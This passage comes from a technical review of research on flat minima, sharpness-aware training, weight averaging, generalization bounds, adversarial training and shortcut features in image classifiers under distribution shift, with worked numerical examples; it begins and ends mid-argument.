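Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that pooling models can reverse a trend (Simpson's paradox). Among networks trained without augmentation or similar techniques, flatter ones had smaller in-distribution gaps. Augmentation lowers the gap but raises sharpness, so in a mixed collection the sharper networks can have the smaller gaps. The residual networks of Andriushchenko and colleagues behaved similarly, with clear positive correlations among networks that shared the same augmentation but weak or negative ones overall. A study that varies only the learning rate can therefore support the opposite conclusion about flatness from one that also varies augmentation, on both the source and the target.

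## Training for flatness and the bounds that justify it

Training methods that seek flat minima can reduce error under distribution shift, but their gains don't closely follow how flat the resulting models are. On five benchmarks with unseen image domains, averaging the weights along training raised mean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while a method that targets sharpness directly raised it by only 0.3 points. In these experiments, researchers change the training to make models flatter and check whether target accuracy improves, whereas correlational studies compare models that happen to differ in sharpness.

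### How sharpness-aware minimization works

The best-known of these methods is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues published in 2021. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss, and *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts* (2024) gives its objective as

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

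The inner maximum equals the loss at $w$ plus the worst-case sharpness, so SAM tries to keep both low. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
4. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from the higher point.

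SAM requires two gradient computations per step instead of one. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) describes two approximations in the method. SAM treats the loss as linear when finding the worst nearby point, and it does not account for how that point would move if $w$ changed.

A network with a single weight shows why SAM avoids sharp minima. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, with a learning rate of 0.01 and ρ = 0.05. If the curvature λ is 100, ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, but SAM ends up jumping back and forth between 0.05 and −0.05. From 0.05, it climbs to 0.10, computes a gradient of 10 there, and uses that gradient to move 0.1 from its starting point, to −0.05. If λ is 1, the jumps eventually shrink to between about 0.00025 and −0.00025. SAM can't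 settle at the sharp minimum, and in a network with many weights the jumps may carry it to a flatter one.

### Averaging weights with SWAD

SWAD, the method of Cha and colleagues, seeks flat weights without computing sharpness. It trains the network normally and averages the weights from every step within one stretch of training. The stretch begins when the loss on held-out source images stops falling, and ends when that loss has risen 20 or 30% above its level at the start of the stretch, depending on the dataset. Ordinary training tended to stop near the edge of a flat region, while the averaged weights lay closer to the middle. In every comparison on PACS, SWAD found flatter weights than ordinary training, SAM or less frequent averaging.

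Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on five DomainBed datasets, using a residual network pretrained on ImageNet and holding out each domain in turn. The datasets were PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wild animals at different camera sites) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). The table shows target accuracy in percent.

| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
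|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, earlier results | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Ordinary, new run | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM and SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

The paper reports that SWAD gains 3.6 points over the earlier results. But Cha and colleagues trained three times as long on DomainNet, which by itself improved ordinary training there by 3.1 points. Their new run of ordinary training is the fairer baseline, and against it SWAD gains 2.7 points on average and SAM gains 0.3. SAM's results varied widely across datasets, with gains of about 2 points each on VLCS and OfficeHome and a loss of 4.5 on TerraIncognita.

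A separate experiment on PACS also measured source accuracy, so we can calculate the drop from source to target. Ordinary training scored 96.6% on the source and 85.3% on the target, a drop of 11.3 points. SAM added 0.8 points on the source but only 0.2 on the target, so the drop grew to 11.9. SWAD added 1.1 points on the source and 1.8 on the target, so the drop shrank to 10.6. SWAD also helped more under shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet, adding 0.5 points on ImageNet and 2.1 on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons.

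### SAM on four other shifts

Schapiro and Zhao compared Adam, a standard optimizer, with SAM and seven of its variants on four shifts. The target data were digits rotated by 60 degrees, digits with every pixel value raised by 1, forest plots farther from water than the source plots, and school portraits from later years.

| Target | Adam | SAM | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 25.3 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
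| Raised pixel values | 85.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 |
| Forest plots | 69.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Portraits | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |

The 4.76% average improvement that the paper reports for SAM is relative. The average gain is 3.4 percentage points, and about two-thirds of it comes from the raised pixel values. The last column shows the best method for each target, and choosing that method requires target labels.

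The SAM runs also used a higher learning rate than the Adam runs (0.01 versus 0.001). The learning rate can affect both flatness and target accuracy, as it seems to have done in the fine-tuned CLIP models, so some of the gain may come from the learning rate rather than from SAM's uphill step.

SAM made little difference on a large shift. Schapiro and Zhao also gave the networks unlabeled digits at angles between the source and the target and let them train on their own predictions, one angle at a time. With Adam, accuracy on the rotated digits rose from 25.3% to 93.8%. Switching to SAM added another 0.7 points.

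### What SWAD's bound depends on

The theoretical case for SWAD is an upper bound on the target loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the training data consist of $m$ examples from $I$ source domains, then with high probability

$$L_T(w) < \max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\hat L_S(w+\delta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\eta)}{m}} .$$

- **Worst nearby training loss.** This is the training loss plus the worst-case sharpness. It is the only part that depends on flatness, and the only part that differs between two networks with the same architecture and training data.
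- **Divergence.** $\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)$ measures the distance between source domain $i$ and the target. It depends on the images and not on the trained network.
- **Sampling term.** The square root depends on the number of examples, the architecture and the radius γ. Here $v_k$ is the VC dimension of one region of the weight space, $N$ is the number of such regions, and η is the allowed probability of failure.

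The bound is far too loose to predict an error rate. If source and target images never look alike, as with photographs and sketches, each divergence is 2 and the divergence term alone is 1, the highest possible loss. The sampling term can be much larger. It grows with $N$, which is roughly the width of the weight space divided by γ, raised to the power of the number of weights. With 23 million weights, a weight space ten times as wide as γ and 10,000 images, the sampling term exceeds 70.

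Even if the bound were tight, its form wouldn't support the conjecture that flat minima help more under shift. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the flatness term and the divergence don't interact, so reducing sharpness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes this criticism and says the relationship between flatness and generalization under shift is not yet clear.

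In the derivation, the target loss is at most the source loss plus half the divergence, and sharpness is used only to bound the source loss. But one can estimate the source loss directly from held-out source images, which makes sharpness unnecessary. This is consistent with the finding of Vedantam and colleagues that sharpness barely improved on source error as a predictor.

Schapiro and Zhao's own bound has a similar weakness. It adds up sharpness, the distance between the two domains, and the distance between the weights of two models, one for each domain. They assume that a small change in an example can change its loss only by a limited amount. For a single model, this assumption already limits the difference between source and target loss in terms of the distance between the domains, so adding sharpness makes the bound looser. They also find that, with intermediate domains, their bound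 is asymptotically no better than an earlier one without sharpness.

### A bound that connects sharpness to the shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, connect sharpness to the shift more directly. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells and ask how much a model's loss varies within a cell. Let ε be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in its cell. If the loss is at most $M$ and there are $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

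$$L_T \le \hat L_S + M\,d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(2/\eta)}{n}} .$$

The distance $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the source and target shares of examples in each cell. If a shift moves examples only within their cells, $d$ is zero and the effect on the loss depends on ε. The bound includes 2ε because one ε covers the in-distribution gap and the other covers the move from source to target. Larger cells reduce $d$ and the square-root term but tend to raise ε.

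Sharpness enters through a second theorem, which limits ε. Sharpness here is $\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the squared size of the weights times the sum of the curvatures, and

$$\epsilon \le \frac{r^2}{2L^2}\Big(c\,\kappa+\frac{4r}{3}\Big),$$

where $c$ depends on the training data and the size of the network. The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with random, fixed incoming weights. Training changes only the output weights.
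- Within each cell, the curvature of the loss with respect to the example changes at a rate of at most $L$.
- The training example with the highest loss in each cell lies within $r/L$ of a point where the loss is lowest.

Even then, the inequality holds only with a certain probability over the random weights. A connection between curvature in the weights and curvature in the input is plausible because, in such a network, both are affected by how the loss curves with the output. Zou and colleagues find similar relationships in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and in two-layer diagonal networks, but acknowledge that there is still no general theorem.

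This bound can be very loose too. One of their experiments uses 500 training examples and 1,000 cells. With a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone would then be about 5.

The ridge regression experiment by Zou and colleagues also has a simpler explanation than flatness. They trained on one set of true coefficients and then rotated these by an angle α to create the target. A stronger penalty gave a flatter model and a lower loss under large rotations, but it also shrinks the coefficients, which can lower that loss by itself. Suppose a model learns the direction of the source coefficients correctly but gives them length $c$ instead of 1. Its target loss is then proportional to $c^2-2c\cos\alpha+1$. At 180 degrees, where every right answer changes sign, this is 4 for $c=1$ and 2.25 for $c=0.5$. The model with $c=0.5$ does better there because its predictions are closer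 to zero. It does worse on the source, where the same expression with α = 0 gives 0.25 for $c=0.5$ and 0 for $c=1$.

Zou and colleagues also plotted sharpness against target accuracy for deeper networks on rotated digits, PACS and tissue images from different hospitals. Flatter networks tended to be more accurate. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, so the plots add evidence of a correlation but don't test the bound.

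### Why an upper bound doesn't rank models

An upper bound limits how large an error can be, but the actual error may lie anywhere below that limit. Suppose model A has a bound of 0.9 and an error of 0.2, and model B has a bound of 0.6 and an error of 0.4. Both bounds are correct, yet they rank the models in the wrong order. To guarantee the right order, one would also need to know that the bound exceeds the error by a similar amount for both models, and none of these proofs establishes that.

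A quantity can also appear in a valid bound without being related to error. For example, if the error is at most 0.6, it is also at most 0.6 plus the number of letters in the model's name. Sharpness has a better justification than name length, but its presence in a bound is not evidence that it predicts anything.

Bounds for a whole class of models are even less suited to ranking. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives one from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. The paper treats each source domain as one draw from a larger population of domains, and part of its bound shrinks as the number of source domains grows. With a fixed representation of the images, the limit on the train-to-shifted gap is the same for every classifier in the class, so it can't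 be used to choose among them. The bound also depends on the curvature of the space in which the network represents images, rather than the curvature of the loss, and it gets smaller as that curvature increases.

### Averaging as a substitute for an ensemble

SWAD's success may have little to do with flatness, because averaging weights resembles using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Ramé and colleagues show that the two nearly coincide when the weights lie close together. For squared error and $M$ averaged networks, the expected target error is

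$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}\Big]+O(\Delta^2).$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. Variance is how much the predictions of single runs scatter, covariance is how much the predictions of two runs deviate in the same direction, and Δ is the distance between the weights. With 20 networks and a variance of 1, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.53 if the covariance is 0.5, and to 0.91 if it is 0.9. Averaging therefore helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

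Under simplifying assumptions, variance grows as the target images move away from the source images. This would explain why averaging helps more under shift, which the flatness bound can't explain. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, so it shouldn't help when the relation between images and labels changes. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this on images of digits where the correlation between color and label is reversed from source to target.

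The two explanations also make different predictions about combining SAM with averaging. If flatness is what matters, the combination should do best. On the "Art" domain of OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging along a run and SAM gave similarly flat networks, but averaging gave the more accurate one. The combination was flatter than either method alone and less accurate than averaging. With independent runs, accuracy on the same domain was:

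| Networks | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Average of 20 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

Networks from different points of a SAM run also disagreed less with one another than those from an ordinary run, so there was less to gain from averaging them. In Cha and colleagues' results, SWAD with SAM scored 1.4 points lower on average than SWAD alone. They hadn't tuned SAM for the combination, which may explain some of the drop. Without a shift, averaging SAM's weights can help, as *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) found for a network that processes computer code.

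### Equally flat networks with opposite results

When SAM works, flatness may not be the reason. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show this on a task without distribution shift. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained small two-layer networks on 100 examples with SAM and defined sharpness as the sum of the curvatures.

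| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | yes | yes |
| With bias terms | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

With a bias term, which is a constant added to a unit's input, one can build a network in which each training example has its own hidden unit that responds to nothing else. This network fits all 100 examples and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. Another network needs only four active units to compute the right answer for every input.

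These two networks are equally flat. For a network $f$ that fits its training data exactly, the sum of the curvatures is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2,$$

which involves only the training inputs. On this task it can't be lower than $4\sqrt{31}\approx 22$, and both networks reach that minimum. Sharpness can't distinguish between them, although one is always right and the other fails on every new input.

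In the networks with bias terms, SAM's solutions were flatter than those from ordinary gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse. With layer normalization, which rescales the signals for each input separately, flat memorizing solutions also exist, yet SAM found a solution that generalized almost perfectly. Low sharpness alone therefore can't explain why SAM found that solution, and Wen and colleagues don't know what does.

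Mason-Williams and colleagues found a similar result under distribution shift, where SAM made their residual networks both sharper and more accurate on corrupted images.

### Flat overall but sharp in each domain

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *DGSAM* that when the source data come from several domains, the total loss can be flat at points where the loss of each domain is sharp. They call these points fake flat minima.

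Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and its losses on two domains are $|w-1|$ and $|w+1|$. The average loss is 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, so at $w=0$ it has a sharpness of zero for any radius up to 1. With a radius of 0.5, however, each domain's loss has a worst-case sharpness of 0.5. Moving the weight in either direction lowers one domain's loss and raises the other's by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged. In a more elaborate example with two weights, both SAM and ordinary training ended up in a fake flat minimum of this kind.

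The cancellation affects only worst-case sharpness. The average-case sharpness of the total loss is the average of the domains' individual values. It can still hide an imbalance, since an average of 2 may come from two domains with sharpness 2 or from one with 0 and one with 4.

Song and colleagues' method, DGSAM, climbs along the gradient of each source domain's loss in turn instead of the gradient of the total loss. It reuses these gradients to descend, so with three source domains it needs four domain gradients per step, while SAM needs six. Its average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets was 67.2%, compared with 64.5% for SAM and 66.9% for SWAD. Nearly half of its lead over SAM came from TerraIncognita, where SAM does badly. Combining DGSAM with SWAD gave 67.8%, so seeking flatness and averaging weights don't always conflict.

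Seeking a stronger kind of flatness alone doesn't seem to be enough. GAM, another variant, minimizes the largest gradient in a neighborhood of the weights. *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes this as a stronger form of flatness than SAM's, but GAM averaged 64.4%, slightly below SAM. SAGM, which also encourages the gradients at the original and perturbed weights to agree, reached 66.1%.

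Song and colleagues also measured worst-case sharpness on DomainNet. DGSAM lowered average sharpness over the five source domains from 4.79 to 2.98 and sharpness on the unseen domain from 70.59 to 42.46. Average accuracy on DomainNet rose by 1.2 points. Source sharpness therefore ranked the two methods correctly, although for both, the loss was about 14 times as sharp on the unseen domain as on the source domains.

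## Margins, attacked inputs and shortcut features

A classifier with a large margin on its training data can still fail on a changed distribution if the margin comes from a feature that is no longer reliable there. Margins can also mislead without such a change. In a study of 1,344 image classifiers, those with larger margins on deliberately altered training images tended to have larger gaps on altered test images (Kendall's tau of 0.79). A simple two-feature example shows that no measure computed from the source distribution alone can rank models correctly under every shift.

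### The robust generalization gap

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. PGD, a common attack, changes the image in several small steps that each raise the network's loss, while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. Adversarial training applies such attacks to the training images and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly.

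Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested how well generalization measures predict the robust generalization gap, which is

$$a_{\text{train}}^{\text{attacked}}-a_{\text{test}}^{\text{attacked}} .$$

They used ten-step PGD and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the same definition and number of steps.

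The robust gap is closer to an in-distribution gap on a harder task. The training and test images both come from the source and the attack alters both, so it is not a train-to-shifted gap. Suppose a network classifies 85% of the original test images correctly, 60% of the attacked training images and 50% of the attacked test images. Its robust gap is 10 points, but its drop from original to attacked test images is 35 points. The attack also uses each network's own gradients, so different networks are evaluated on different images.

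An attack and an ordinary distribution shift can occur together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes a network trained on modified CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under attack was lower on modified test images than on the modified training images, which is a generalization gap. Its accuracy under attack was lower still on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which also involve a distribution shift.

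### Correlations in 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues trained networks of three architectures on CIFAR-10, using either ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training. They also varied the strength of the training attack, the optimizer, the batch size, data augmentation, extra training data and early stopping. The robust gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images.

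The table shows Kendall's tau over all pairs of networks. A positive tau in the first column means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have a larger robust gap.

| Measure | Robust gap | Attacked test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, original training images | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
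| Change in output under attack | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Norm of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Distance from initialization | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case sharpness | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness under random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.42 |

The probability margin is the probability of the right class minus that of the best wrong class, averaged over the images. (The paper's summary describes the correlation between margin and gap as negative, but this is true only of the loss. The paper's own tables give a positive correlation for the probability margin.)

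Smoother networks, whose outputs change less under attack, also tended to have larger gaps. Networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps but lower accuracy on attacked test images. Networks that were flatter under random weight changes tended to have larger gaps and higher accuracy. Here too, choosing the network with the smallest predicted gap would often mean choosing a less accurate one.

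None of these measures was reliable when only one training setting changed at a time, as in the granulated score of Jiang and colleagues. Average correlations were sometimes high, but the results varied widely between groups of networks. Kim and colleagues therefore also did the reverse, fixing one setting and computing tau over all networks that shared it, which made the norm measures look better. With the architecture fixed, tau rose from 0.18 to 0.37 for the product of Frobenius norms and from 0.18 to 0.32 for distance from initialization. The logarithm of the product of norms was roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest architecture and 140 to 200 for one of the larger ones, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects their size.

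Boundary thickness, a relative of the margin, had almost no correlation with the gap overall (−0.02), but it correlated strongly among networks trained with the standard form of adversarial training. The work that proposed the measure had tested only such networks.

Kim and colleagues then studied more than 100 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models that resist attacks, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The probability margins and the norm of the input gradient again correlated with the robust gap on all three datasets. The path norm had a tau of only 0.09 on CIFAR-100, but 0.55 among networks with the same architecture.

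### How a larger margin can accompany a larger gap

Part of the correlation of 0.79 follows from the definition of the gap. A network with large margins on attacked training images classifies most of them correctly, and a high accuracy on those images makes the gap larger unless test accuracy rises equally. Consider three invented networks:

| Network | Attacked training accuracy, % | Attacked test accuracy, % | Robust gap, points |
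|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Adversarial training, continued | 100 | 47 | 53 |

If the margin on attacked training images grows from the first network to the third, its tau is 1 with the gap but 1/3 with test accuracy, because it ranks the last two networks in the wrong order for accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results show a milder form of the same pattern. When they compared only networks with nearly the same loss on attacked training images, the correlation between margin and gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13. The norm of the input gradient kept the strongest correlation, at −0.35, so its correlation does not come only from how closely a network fits its training data.

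The third invented network shows robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in adversarial training while accuracy on attacked test images falls. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports a standard CIFAR-10 run in which attacked test accuracy peaked at 53.0% and ended at 46.4%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that the effect is stronger when the attack may change pixels by up to 8/255 than when the limit is 2/255. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), robust overfitting remains a problem in recent work.

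*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) offers memorization as an explanation. Some images naturally lie near a decision boundary, and an attack can push them so close to another class that full confidence in the original label is no longer appropriate. Training still requires full confidence, which the network can achieve only by memorizing the image. With one kind of adversarial training, a network reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images whose labels were random, although such a network can't do better than chance on new images. Several recently proposed complexity measures failed to explain the robust gap when Dong and colleagues included networks trained on random labels.

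Kim and colleagues also observed that the networks with high attacked test accuracy had an average loss of 0.5 to 1.0 on attacked training images, which fits this account. If every image had the same loss, the network would give the right class a probability of about 37 to 61%. Larger margins seem to help up to a point and then indicate memorization.

Theory suggests the opposite relationship. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) gives a bound on the robust gap that shrinks as the margin grows, but only if the norms of the weights stay the same. In trained networks they usually don't, since fitting difficult images with a large margin may require larger weights.

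### Weight size and curvature combined

Xu and Zhang responded to these results by combining weight size and curvature in a single index. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound with random noise of variance $\sigma_k^2$ on the weights of layer $k$. Up to constants, each layer adds

$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}+\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2 ,$$

where λ is a constant and $\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$ is the sum of the curvatures of the loss on attacked images in that layer's weights. More noise lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best noise level, the sum is proportional to $\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$, and adding this up over the layers gives the Weight-Curvature Index. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the index unchanged.

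The index rose and fell with the robust gap as residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This mainly shows that the two change together during a training run. A harder test is to rank finished networks that differ in many settings, as Kim and colleagues did.

Xu and Zhang also used the index to adjust the learning rate late in training, which raised final accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images from 46.4% to 53.0%. The standard run had also reached 53.0% at its peak, so most of the benefit came from avoiding robust overfitting. Peak accuracy rose only from 53.0% to 53.8%. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that the index takes a lot of computation and sometimes fluctuates sharply for reasons they don't understand.

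### Resistance to attacks and reliance on backgrounds

Resistance to attacks carries over to some shifts. *RobustBench* (2020) found a clear positive correlation between accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and accuracy on attacked images from shifted versions of the dataset. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained models on several image domains and tested them on attacked images from an unseen one. Resistance carried over there too, but how well it carried over had little relation to how similar the domains looked.

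Resistance to attacks does not guarantee accuracy on shifted images that nobody has attacked. A network resists attacks if its training images lie far from the decision boundary, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) treats the two properties as the same. Adversarial training therefore directly enlarges one kind of margin. But Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can also make a network rely more on shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in the source data but may not elsewhere.

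They prove this for linear regression. For example, suppose a model has two features, the second of which is the shortcut, and both equal the label $y$, which is 1 or −1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give the output $y$. An attack that may move the input by a total distance ε can change the first output by ε but the second by only 0.71ε, because it has to divide the movement between two features. Using the shortcut as well therefore makes the model harder to attack. If the attack may instead change every feature by up to ε, it can change both outputs by ε, and the shortcut brings no benefit. A larger shortcut does help against this second attack. If the shortcut is $3y$, the weights (0, 1/3) also give $y$, and the attack can change that output by only ε/3.

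Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 residual networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, using two architectures, both types of attack limit and five attack strengths. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so they divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same as for ordinary networks on corrupted images, but lower on ObjectNet. Corruptions such as blur affect the object and background alike and preserve the link between them, whereas ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds break it.

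Tests with swapped backgrounds support this explanation. Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random backgrounds. It fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image, and for five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In the most extreme case mentioned, accuracy fell by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same architecture.

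Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a model with a true feature and a shortcut, both with Gaussian noise. Training on attacked data can reduce reliance on the shortcut when the attack can change each feature only by a limited amount and the shortcut is only moderately reliable in the source data. If the shortcut is almost always right, this still happens when the true feature separates the classes more easily than the shortcut does. The experiments use only synthetic data.

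### Margin maximization and shortcuts

Ordinary training can favor shortcuts for a similar reason. When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on the usual loss slowly approaches the separator with the largest margin. This separator may use a shortcut even if the true feature always predicts the correct label.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains how a classifier can get a larger margin by using a shortcut feature. Suppose most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand, and a few animals stand on the other background. The classifier could separate all the animals by shape, but a large dataset contains some animals with ambiguous shapes, so the margin would be small. It can get a larger margin by using the background for the majority and shape for the exceptions,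 because there are few exceptions and so probably few ambiguous shapes among them.

For example, let the shape feature be $y$ for the majority and $5y$ for the exceptions, and let the background be $2y$ for the majority and $-2y$ for the exceptions. A classifier that uses only shape, with weights (1, 0), has a margin of 1, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. The largest possible margin is 2.12, which comes from the weights (1/3, 1/3) and gives every training example a score of $y$. Both classifiers label all the training data correctly. If the majority's background then changes from $2y$ to $-2y$, the large-margin classifier gives those examples a score of $-y/3$ and mislabels all of them, while the shape-only classifier still labels them correctly.

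Nagarajan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and added a feature that stood for a background color. The stronger the link between color and class in training, the worse the largest-margin classifier did when they reversed the link. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 images with a colored line lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy when the line's color no longer matched the class.

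Networks can also come to rely on shortcuts for reasons other than a large margin. In another experiment, a network trained on two copies of every image, one with the shortcut agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. The agreeing copies were then repeated until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repeating examples doesn't change which separator has the largest margin, but the network still relied more on the shortcut, because the early steps of gradient descent follow the majority and later steps correct this very slowly.

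Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the problem can arise even with more training examples than weights. Each of their 1,000 examples had 300 features: the label itself, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. In the target data, the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time. A linear model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on the target data.

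The model used the shortcut on the examples where the shortcut worked and memorized the noise in the rest. On new data it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't. This implies an accuracy of about 84% on the source and 36% on the target, so the in-distribution gap was about 16 points and the shift drop about 48. A model that used only the label feature would have had no gap or drop.

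Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to have larger margins where the shortcut works than where it fails, and penalizing very large margins reduces this difference. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer features than examples, a model with exactly equal margins uses only the true feature. The proof assumes that the true feature always predicts the label correctly.

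### Two classifiers under two shifts

In another task, neither feature is perfect. The true feature is $y$ and the shortcut is $3y$, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Classifier A has the weights (1, 3)/√10, and classifier C has the weights (1, 0) and so ignores the shortcut. Both sets of weights have length 1, so each classifier's score has noise of variance 1, and its margin before noise is its average score for the right class:

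$$\text{A: } \frac{1\cdot 1+3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 3.16,\qquad \text{C: } 1 .$$

A classifier is wrong when the noise outweighs the margin, which happens 0.08% of the time for A and 15.9% for C. If the shortcut reverses on the target and becomes $-3y$, A's average score falls to (1 − 9)/√10 ≈ −2.53, and A is wrong 99.4% of the time. If the true feature reverses instead, A's average score is (−1 + 9)/√10 ≈ 2.53, and C's is −1.

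| Classifier | Margin | Source error, % | Error if the shortcut reverses, % | Error if the true feature reverses, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.16 | 0.08 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 84.1 |

The margin ranks the classifiers correctly on the source and when the true feature reverses, but incorrectly when the shortcut reverses. Ranking them by how equal each classifier's margins are is no better, because it also favors A, whose margins vary less relative to their size.

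Both classifiers are fixed in advance without using any training data, so their expected in-distribution gap is zero and the example isolates the drop caused by the shift. If the shortcut reverses, A drops by about 99 points and C by 0. If the true feature reverses, A drops by 0.5 points and C by 68.

It is fair to let the true feature reverse, because nothing in the source data marks it as true. Calling a feature "true" is a prediction that it will stay reliable on the target, and someone who has only the source data could have the names "true" and "shortcut" the wrong way round.

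### What a source-only measure can't do

A measure computed without the target gives a model the same number for every target. If two models rank in opposite orders under two shifts, the measure must misrank them under one of the shifts, unless it gives both the same number. This applies to margins, norms, sharpness and any other measure computed without the target.

The argument extends to a whole collection of models. If two test sets put a share $q$ of the pairs in opposite orders, the measure gets each of those pairs wrong on one of the two sets. Ignoring ties, its sign errors on the two sets add up to at least $q$, and so

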